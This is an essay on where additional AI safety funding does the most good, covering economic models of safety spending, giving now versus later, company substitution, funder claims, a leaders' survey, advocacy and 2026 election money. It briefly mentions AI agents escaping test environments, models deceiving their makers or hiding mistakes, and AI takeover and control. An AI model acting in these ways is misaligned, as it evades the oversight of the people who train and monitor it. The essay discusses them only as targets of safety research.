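Better evidence of risk also helps, more by showing where the danger lies than by raising anyone's estimate of it. AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023. But incidents such as the Hugging Face breach show what kinds of failure occur in practice, so funders can direct money to the right problems.

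Shorter timelines raise k for quick work and lower it for slow work. If powerful AI will arrive in a few years, others have less time to do the necessary work, so a contribution now matters more. But a research programme that needs fifteen years becomes almost worthless.

Rising costs have lowered k. The Singularity Institute paid at most $80,000 a year in 2011, while Resolution needs $160 million, partly because it must pay high salaries and buy a lot of computing. The opportunities have plausibly improved enough to offset an eightfold fall, but offsetting a 62-fold fall would take much larger improvements than anyone has demonstrated.

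### Underfunded in total, or valuable at the margin?

In the 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt distinguished how much the world should spend on a problem in total from how much good the next dollar would do. Climate change could deserve enormous total spending and still be a poor choice for a small donor if others have already funded the best projects.

The most detailed economic argument about AI risk concerns total spending to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) begins with the roughly $10 million that US government agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim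 that 4% was the right amount.

In Jones's formula, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. With cautious guesses, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

In the baseline of his full model, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time, and half of that risk is unavoidable. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

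| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. But it was zero in 33.1% of them, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In the baseline, the first dollar of spending brings benefits worth about three dollars. If spending were five times less effective, that dollar would bring 60 cents and the best amount would drop to zero. Nobody knows how effective the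 spending would be, so the 8.1% average depends on a guess about its effectiveness.

These totals count only the lives of Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue, without appealing to the welfare of people in the far future, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

Spending 1% of US GDP would mean more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who quotes Jones as saying "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Impatient_Longtermist (2025) compared Jones's range with an estimate of just over $100 million for global spending in 2024, and concluded that the United States should spend thousands of times more. One percent of GDP is about 170 times the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, and including the safety budgets of AI companies would narrow the gap further.

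None of this shows that the next dollar should go to AI safety. A commenter on that post noted that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, their benefits are worth 2,000 times their cost, compared with three times for the first dollar in Jones's baseline. The comparison is unfair to AI safety, because Jones leaves out everyone outside the United States and because each of the first few hundred million dollars might do much more good than the average dollar of a trillion-dollar programme.

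Jones's model can't show whether they would, because his equation for risk gives almost the same result for a field with $9 million as for one with $554 million. Even the larger sum is about 0.002% of US GDP. In his baseline, raising spending from nothing to that level would lower the value of the next dollar by about 0.01%. The model leaves out the scarcity of trained people and good projects, which makes returns diminish in a field of a thousand people. It could therefore be true both that governments should spend hundreds of billions on AI safety and that an extra million dollars this year would achieve much less than it would have in 2017.

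### Giving now or later

Work on a distant danger is easy to misdirect. Someone in 2014 who expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050 could have spent ten years on the wrong risk, or on a method that later tools made unnecessary. Research on a specific risk or method might therefore have been worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be closer to the arrival of human-level AI.

However, early work can also multiply later effort. An hour spent recruiting people to a small field might lead to a hundred hours of research, and a field can change direction more easily before thousands of people have committed to the old one. Some research has to be done in sequence, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for starting late.

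This reasoning favoured spending early money on training, recruitment and strategy, and later money on research into particular risks. The $250,000 grant that helped start MATS is consistent with this, as early spending on training. If transformative AI is now only a few years away, as Coefficient Giving thinks it may be, the balance should have moved towards research, because a new training programme is less useful if its graduates will have only a year or two to work before transformative AI arrives.

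The best time to give also depends on what other donors will do. Suppose a donor has $200,000 for a charity that expects $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year, when employees of a newly listed AI company can sell their shares. If the donor gives everything now, the charity's budgets will be $1.2 million and $10 million. If the donor splits the gift evenly, they will be $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9% or next year's by 1%. With logarithmic returns, it does about nine times as much good this year as next, and with square-root returns, about three times as much.

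Manifund expects funding across the whole field to grow by less than the tenfold rise in that example, from $566 million in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026. On those figures, a dollar given in 2025 would have been about 3.3 times as valuable as one given in 2026 with logarithmic returns, or 1.8 times with square-root returns. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between early 2026 and its listing in November. An employee who held its shares and gave later could have given more, which could have made up for much or all of the lost value per dollar.

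Large funders can also reduce the advantage of giving early. If Coefficient Giving expects donations to rise sharply in 2027, it can spend more of its own money in 2026, until a dollar does about as much good in either year. A charity that expects more donations next year can similarly spend some of its reserves now.

The argument for giving early also assumes that each year brings opportunities that will be gone the next. If all that matters is how much research is finished before dangerous AI arrives, $100,000 adds the same amount whether it is given this year or next. Giving early is better when it lets an organisation hire and train people who can put later donations to use.

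### Work that companies would do anyway

After the Hugging Face breach, some people worried about AI risk argued that many safety grants add very little. A company spends on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment. If a charity pays for research the company can use, the company reaches that point sooner and spends less itself. For example, if a foundation spends $4 million on a method for stopping agents from escaping test environments, and the company then cuts $3 million from its own work on the problem, the grant adds only $1 million of research.

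80,000 Hours counts only the resources of people deliberately working on a problem, but gives the problem a lower tractability score if others are already making progress on it for their own reasons. Commercial interest in safety therefore lowers k for research that companies want, but not for research they have no reason to fund. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it funded outside theoretical research through the Alignment Project.

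How much a grant adds depends on how far companies cut back in response, and there is little evidence about that. The Superalignment team's shortage of computing shows that companies ration safety work, but nobody has shown that they ration it more when outsiders do more of it. Outside research can also lead companies to do more safety work, because a company is more likely to adopt a method that somebody else has shown to work, and an outside test that finds a fault gives the company something to fix. The argument is strongest for grants that pay for something a company would probably have produced within a few months.

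A related argument applies the same logic to governments. Officials and voters respond to visible failures, so research that prevents small failures also removes some of the pressure for strict laws. If that pressure would have forced companies to be more careful, the research may achieve nothing in the long run. It could even do harm, if a frightening but survivable incident would have led to an international treaty. The argument stops applying once AI systems are capable of taking over, because there might be nobody left to learn from the next failure.

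The events of 2026 only partly support this argument. Members of Congress soon cited the Hugging Face breach in support of a bill, but by the end of November the international response consisted of talks, a proposed compact and the voluntary Paris Call. If incidents produce attention but few binding rules, preventing one sacrifices less than the argument assumes. Incidents also harm people, and nobody can be sure in advance that a failure will stay small.

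The argument also applies to some kinds of safety research more than others. Training a model to hide its mistakes would remove warning signs without making it safer. Tests that catch a model deceiving its makers provide warning signs that can alarm officials before anyone gets hurt. The people who make these arguments recommend funding political campaigning, ways to verify treaties and ambitious work on alignment, all of which companies have little commercial reason to provide. Campaigning has its own substitution problem, because AI companies can respond by spending more on lobbying, although that at least costs them money.

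### Research that does harm

Some safety research could make the world more dangerous. Making a system do what its users want also makes it more useful, so it is more likely to be released. A cleaning robot that occasionally killed babies would not sell. If researchers fixed that fault but left a rarer and much worse one, they would make a dangerous product profitable.

Suppose that without a piece of research, there is a 20% chance that a company releases a system and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does, so the overall risk is 6%. The research makes the system safer, lowering the chance of catastrophe after release to 10%, but it also makes the company more confident, raising the chance of release to 80%. The overall risk rises to 8%.

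If the system will be released anyway, the result reverses, and the same research would lower the risk from 30% to 10%. The argument that the research is harmful therefore depends on whether safety problems hold companies back. Anthropic's delay to pretraining suggests that they sometimes do, though not for long. Intense competition strengthens the case for the research because it makes it more likely that someone will release a system whatever its faults.

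The value of additional safety research also depends on how systems fail. If making a system somewhat safer makes its failures somewhat less severe, nearly all safety research reduces the damage. But if systems appear safe until they are capable enough to overpower people, partial progress may mainly create false confidence. Research on today's models is more likely to do so if its methods stop working on more capable ones.

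Funding research that companies would not have done doesn't avoid the problem. Fundamental theory is more likely to add something new than research with an obvious commercial use, so it has more potential to reduce risk. But if a theoretical advance were the missing step that made an unsafe system profitable, the funder would bear more responsibility for the harm, because nobody else would have funded the research.

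A research programme can be hard to stop once researchers depend on it for their salaries, especially if they are also the experts a funder would ask about continuing it. This weakens the argument, made by some people, that research of uncertain value should keep its funding because a programme is easier to stop than to start.

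## What funders and donors report about the next dollar

Grant-makers know which applications they turn down, and charities know what they would do with a larger budget, so their accounts are the most direct evidence of what another dollar would achieve. But they all want something from their audience, such as donations, job applications or support for their own kind of work.

### "2-5x as cost-effective"

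In October 2025, Coefficient Giving told prospective donors that it could typically offer them opportunities "2-5x as cost-effective" as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the ones Good Ventures only just considers worth making. Good Ventures is the foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna.

Coefficient Giving gave four reasons for other donors to fund AI safety. Good Ventures declines some grants that its advisers think are excellent, such as grants to certain conservative groups working on AI policy, so other donors can fund these. Policy groups also benefit from funders who suit their audience, such as right-of-centre funders for a right-of-centre group or European funders for a group working on European policy. New funders might spot good projects that Coefficient Giving has missed. Finally, it thinks the whole field receives too little money for the size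 of the risk.

The last reason can't support the claimed multiple. If the whole field is short of money, an extra dollar from Good Ventures also does more good, so the ratio between its value and that of an outside donor's dollar stays the same. The other three reasons could make an outside donor's dollar do more good than one from Good Ventures.

Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any one source. A dollar from another donor can therefore allow a group to accept roughly one more from Good Ventures, which Coefficient Giving describes as an implicit match. For example, if such a group does 1.5 units of good per dollar and Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1, the outside dollar and the matching dollar together do 3 units. Good Ventures could have done 1 unit with its dollar elsewhere, so the outside donor has added 2. If the group were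 no better than the marginal grant, the match would add nothing.

SFF also offered to match up to $1.3 million of gifts to MIRI in 2025. An employee of another charity with an SFF match explained that applicants can choose to receive part of their award as a matching pledge, and that doing so gives them more weight in SFF's selection process. A matching offer is therefore not necessarily a special endorsement.

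The claimed multiple compares two uses of money within AI safety. It doesn't measure how much good either does, or establish whether AI safety is a better cause than malaria prevention. Coefficient Giving published no calculation with the claim. Its total giving has more than doubled since then. If Good Ventures' marginal grants have become less valuable as a result, the multiple could have risen without outside opportunities improving.

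Coefficient Giving gains influence over more money whenever a donor takes its advice, and the announcement invited anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. The multiple applies to opportunities its staff select for these large donors, so small donors choosing on their own shouldn't expect to do as well. Still, it is unusual for an adviser to tell other donors that their money would do more good than its main client's.

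### Too few grant-makers

By May 2026, Coefficient Giving was warning that very few people could find and assess projects for the dozens of philanthropists who hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. It said a new grant-maker on its staff would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If it hired one person fewer, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

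The $30 million figure is plausible, although it comes from a job advertisement whose deadline Coefficient Giving had just extended because too few people had applied. In late 2025 its technical safety team had three grant investigators and had made over $140 million in grants that year, or about $47 million per investigator. One of its staff estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously assessed AI safety grants. If that many people handled the $1.85 billion Manifund expects for 2026, each would direct between $31 million and $62 million.

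But a grant-maker who directs $30 million does less than $30 million worth of extra good. If the money would otherwise have waited a year, hiring the grant-maker mainly funds the same sort of work a year earlier. That could matter a great deal if powerful AI is close, and much less if it is decades away. If the money would have waited, though, the implicit match looks better, because using a dollar that Good Ventures had no staff to spend elsewhere takes nothing from other grants.

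The staff member also reported that the technical team had tripled in size over the year and increased its grants roughly in proportion, while the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If so, returns were not diminishing much, at least at that scale. Better opportunities may have appeared as fast as the team used up the old ones. However, the team was judging its own grants, most of which were too recent to have produced results.

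### Five groups and $50 million

A commenter who had sometimes evaluated grants for SFF doubted the claimed shortage. They said five organisations could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers; the evaluators Apollo Research and METR; the training programme MATS; and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The commenter called the list a proof of concept that was "not really thought through". Nearly all of these groups had received money from Coefficient Giving, most within the previous year.

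The Coefficient Giving manager who placed the advertisement declined to discuss individual groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. These reasons have different implications for an outside donor.

| Why the gap remains | What another donor's money would probably do |
|---|---|
| The group wants more varied funders | A lot, since money from other sources is scarcer |
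| Extra money would help, but too little to meet Coefficient Giving's standard | Some good, but less than a marginal Coefficient Giving grant |
| The group became able to use more money soon after its last grant | A lot for now, though Coefficient Giving may fill the gap at the next review |
| The group is waiting for staff to assess it | Mostly let the work start sooner |

A donor can rarely tell from outside which of these applies. The manager added that a group might even have just won a large grant that few people had heard about. An organisation's room for more funding, meaning the extra money it could spend well, can therefore disappear after it appeals for money but before a donor gives. METR and Tarbell have another reason to want outside donors, because they limit what they will accept from AI companies and people who work there.

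The commenter also said that SFF hires people temporarily, gives them a month or two to study applicants, and then moves millions of dollars on their advice. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that SFF may be doing harm if it doesn't.

The manager replied that SFF mostly responds to applications, whereas Coefficient Giving was spending more of its time designing new projects and finding people to run them. In a few cases, Coefficient Giving also had private information that made it doubt a group SFF had funded. Its shortage of grant-makers therefore comes partly from choosing a slower method and a higher standard. That may be the right choice, but it leaves some money idle because of how Coefficient Giving works, rather than because the field has no use for it.

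Coefficient Giving's recruitment may also have narrowed the supply. Another staff member had earlier said it needed relatively senior people, perhaps with six years' experience. The manager disagreed and listed four colleagues hired early in their careers, but a reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

### Projects without founders

Coefficient Giving said in late 2025 that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI had no significant project behind them. Its list of gaps included:

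- advising governments in important countries that AI policy groups have neglected
- software to detect and block attempts to steal a model
- tools for spotting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use
- better systems for tracking incidents
- technology for checking that countries keep to an AI treaty.

It had received few promising applications for such work, so it wanted recruiters to find founders. Staff would decide what a project should do, find someone suitable to run it, and persuade that person to take the money. In May 2026 it said dozens of projects still needed starting, including a trustworthy scorecard of AI companies' behaviour. It had closed a public call for proposals to free staff for this work.

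If the field lacks founders, giving more to existing groups won't fill these gaps unless one of those groups takes on the work. One of the people who run MATS has also argued that the field has too few founders. Both accounts come from organisations that would benefit if more capable people entered the field, but Coefficient Giving has no obvious fundraising reason to admit that it can't buy much of what it wants.

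A list of missing projects may also include some that capable people considered and rejected because they thought the projects would fail. A founder whom Coefficient Giving recruits to run a project it designed will probably depend on it for money from the start, which would not reduce the field's reliance on one funder.

### The leaders' survey

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people due to attend. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to make them public. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25%. Half expected that by 2033 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

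The survey asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems "on the current margin", with answers from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

| Problem | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Making the long-run future better, beyond avoiding catastrophe | +0.51 |
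| AI systems taking over because their goals conflict with ours | −0.14 |

On the first problem, 43 of the 59 wanted more resources. The −0.14 is too close to zero to mean much in such a small group, and it combines two opposing views. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

Respondents could also name up to three areas, from a list of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Only 15% of the 58 who answered, or about nine people, chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth.

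The other 85% may consider technical research important but think it already has plenty of money compared with other areas. The result is also consistent with 70% of AI researchers wanting more safety research in 2023, because those researchers were weighing safety against society's other priorities, while the summit's guests were dividing resources within their own movement.

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit, and one attendee's main objection was that its guests represented only perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. Guests had also been able to read essays in which prominent members of the group urged more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays.

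The attendee also found the question ambiguous. Respondents who want every area to grow can answer "more" throughout, unless they assume a fixed budget and have to rate at least one area lower. Many respondents presumably lead organisations in the areas they were ranking, so they could also have been favouring their own budgets.

The claim that talent, not funding, limits the field comes from the organisers' summary of essays that guests wrote for the summit, though people have cited the survey for it. No tally supports the claim. It agrees with what Coefficient Giving says about grant-makers and founders, but the two may not be independent, since many of the same people talk to one another. Money can still help by paying for training and attracting experienced people from other jobs.

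### Research and advocacy

An appeal to donors in spring 2026 argued that AI safety research had plenty of money while political advocacy was severely underfunded. Its main evidence was that the AI industry had spent over $100 million lobbying the US government in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) had spent $310,000. A 501(c)(4) is a US nonprofit that can lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not tax-deductible. The author was starting an advisory service for donors interested in neglected parts of AI safety, so he or she stood to gain clients if readers agreed.

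The $100 million figure is plausible but covers a lot of lobbying that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Registered lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all those registered federally, reported working on such issues at least once that year, but its count includes work on data centres and self-driving vehicles. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* cites an OpenSecrets analysis that found 774 organisations with lobbyists working on AI, and they can't all have been trying to block safety laws.

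The $310,000 understates the other side's lobbying because it covers only what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on its own lobbyists. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* adds $110,000 for an outside firm, although the wiki's automated check could not confirm the total. The comparison is also between one organisation and an entire industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which received $3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024, has a larger team but also works on present harms, so some people might not count it as an AI safety group.

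A former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, made a broader estimate that about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million a year, goes to direct advocacy, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. The $20 million assumes that the whole field receives $800 million. With Manifund's $566 million for 2025, it would be about $14 million. On either figure, the industry spent perhaps five to seven times as much on lobbying as safety groups spent on advocacy, compared with more than 300 times in the appeal. The gap may be larger, since companies also spend money on advertising and public campaigns.

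The appeal also claimed that only three of the 158 grants Coefficient Giving made in 2025 from its fund for advanced AI were for policy work. A reader listed five more recipients, each of which had received more than $1 million, and the author admitted that searching for the word "policy" had not been a reliable method. But all of those groups were 501(c)(3) nonprofits, and US law limits how much they can lobby.

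### Why one advocacy group closed

CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Legis1 reports that CAIP spent $74,165 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 and $531,720 across eight filings since the start of 2024. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, persuaded three offices to accept changes to draft bills, and wrote a model law that would have required licences for the most dangerous AI systems.

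The former employee admitted that nobody knows how much good this did. Several people familiar with funders' decisions blamed the closure mainly on CAIP, which had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles and lost two founding members over disagreements about strategy. The employee later gave these mistakes more weight, but still thought funders held advocacy to too high a standard.

Funders have reasons to be stricter with advocacy than with research. A failed research project usually wastes only its grant, but a clumsy campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan cause or help pass a bad law that lasts for decades. Advocacy is also harder to assess, because much of it happens in private. CAIP's closure therefore doesn't show that a better-run group would also have failed to persuade funders.

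Legal restrictions also affect where donors give. Foundations such as Good Ventures can't fund political campaigns and face tight limits on paying for lobbying, and many donor-advised funds won't give to 501(c)(4)s. In late 2025, one donor planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, partly because most of the donor's charitable money was in a donor-advised fund and couldn't go to political groups. PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3) that organises protests and letter-writing campaigns and can still do some lobbying.

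Donors who can give to either a 501(c)(3) or a 501(c)(4) should account for the tax deduction they would lose by choosing the 501(c)(4). In the appeal's example, a $1 million gift to a 501(c)(3) costs someone earning $5 million a year about $659,000 after the deduction. A 501(c)(4) would receive only $659,000 for the same cost to the donor, so it would need to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. State taxes and gifts of shares change this figure.

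### The election money of 2026

Political money for AI safeguards grew sharply in 2026. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, said by the end of June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of this and later doubled its contribution. On the other side, the industry-backed Leading the Future said in February that it had raised over $125 million. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (Axios, *The AI influence network's power players*, 2026).

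Both networks use super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Industry groups spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour safeguards or distrust the industry spent $44.4 million. The second figure overstates spending by people worried about catastrophe, because it includes AI populists, whom Gage treats as a separate faction from AI safety. Even so, advocacy as a whole was not short of money by the end of 2026.

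Leading the Future had also kept much of its money in reserve. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises figures from Sledge's investigation of the groups' spending, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). By late October the network had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still reported $34 million in hand. It had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

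By April, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to its super PACs, according to a calculation in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The money can't have come from Anthropic's first $20 million, because the company had barred its use in federal elections. Voters therefore couldn't tell who the donors were or what those donors stood to gain.

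It is hard to say what this spending achieved. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in New York and lost his primary. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but it had a motive to describe them that way because it has to persuade its donors to give again.

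In an exit poll Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. If so many people already oppose the industry, another television advertisement may change little, while someone who can turn their anger into a workable law may be very valuable. But people can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without thinking about extinction.

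The spring appeal also claimed that the industry was winning in Congress. The evidence from 2025 is mixed. The Senate passed a bill requiring chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to countries such as China, though Congress left it out of the final law after Nvidia lobbied against it. But Congress twice refused to override state AI laws, and 38 states passed such laws that year, according to Legis1.

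Smaller groups that speak openly about extinction may still be short of money. A reader of the appeal argued that the important division is between research and advocacy, regardless of tax status, and that Palisade and PauseAI US also struggle to find funders. A super PAC's $40 million for advertising does not fund an organisation that briefs congressional staff. ControlAI was accepting only gifts of at least $100,000, which excluded small donors.

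One adviser to political donors estimated that gifts to politicians and super PACs are roughly five times as valuable as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. The appeal repeated this estimate without verification. This multiple and Coefficient Giving's start from different baselines, and neither comes with a published calculation, so the very large figure produced by combining them would be unreliable.

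### Less crowded questions about advanced AI

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, argued in 2025 that the movement should put more effort into problems beyond AI takeover. His list includes the risk that a small group will use AI to seize power, the character companies give their AI systems, whether those systems can suffer, and who will govern activity in space. He thinks these problems together matter at least as much as technical alignment and engineered pandemics, and that far fewer people work on them.

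MacAskill therefore thinks that a person entering one of these areas will generally do more good than another technical safety researcher. Technical researchers can train through MATS and other fellowships, while someone who wants to study AI-assisted coups has almost nowhere to train. Some employers also offer technical researchers starting packages of around $1 million a year, including shares. MacAskill suggested that about 15% of the movement's people should work mainly on newer causes, rising to 30% or more. He works on these questions himself, so he would gain colleagues and probably funding if others agreed.

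He concedes that the new areas can't yet absorb many people, and compares them to work on AI takeover around 2014. That is a serious limitation for a donor, as it was at the Singularity Institute in 2011. One reader warned that beginners could do harm by starting a new field in the wrong direction. Another pointed out that AI ethicists were already studying some of these problems, such as the threat to democracy, so the problems look less neglected if you count researchers outside effective altruism.

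The main reply is that none of this matters if people lose control of AI. A reader of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argued that most of the other problems assume humans will still be in charge. The reader wrote that nobody has shown that a superintelligent system can be aligned, even in principle, so the practical answer is to stop anyone from building one.

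MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord discussed an example that helps explain the disagreement. In it, even if AI never takes over, other problems will destroy half the value the future could have had. The table shows how much of the future's potential value one should expect to keep, and how much it would help to make progress on each problem.

| Chance of AI takeover | Value expected now | If the chance of takeover halves | If the other losses halve |
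|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 49.75% | 74.25% |
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| 90% | 5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes MacAskill calling the takeover risk high but not extreme, "e.g. 1%-40%". Across that range, halving the other losses does more good than halving the chance of takeover. For someone who puts the risk at 90%, halving the chance of takeover does nine times as much good as halving the other losses. The 50% figure for the other losses is invented, and the comparison assumes that both kinds of progress cost the same. MacAskill would say progress on the newer problems is cheaper because so few people have tried, while critics would say it is slower because nobody knows how to begin.

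Others think technical alignment itself is still short of people. In 2023, *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* compared about 300 full-time technical safety researchers with at least 100,000 people in machine learning. The number of safety researchers has since grown, but so has the number of people building AI.

Safety research is also spread unevenly. Very few conference papers are about controlling AI systems that might work against their users. A donor who accepts MacAskill's reasoning about crowded fields could therefore apply it within technical safety and fund work on AI control before starting a new field.
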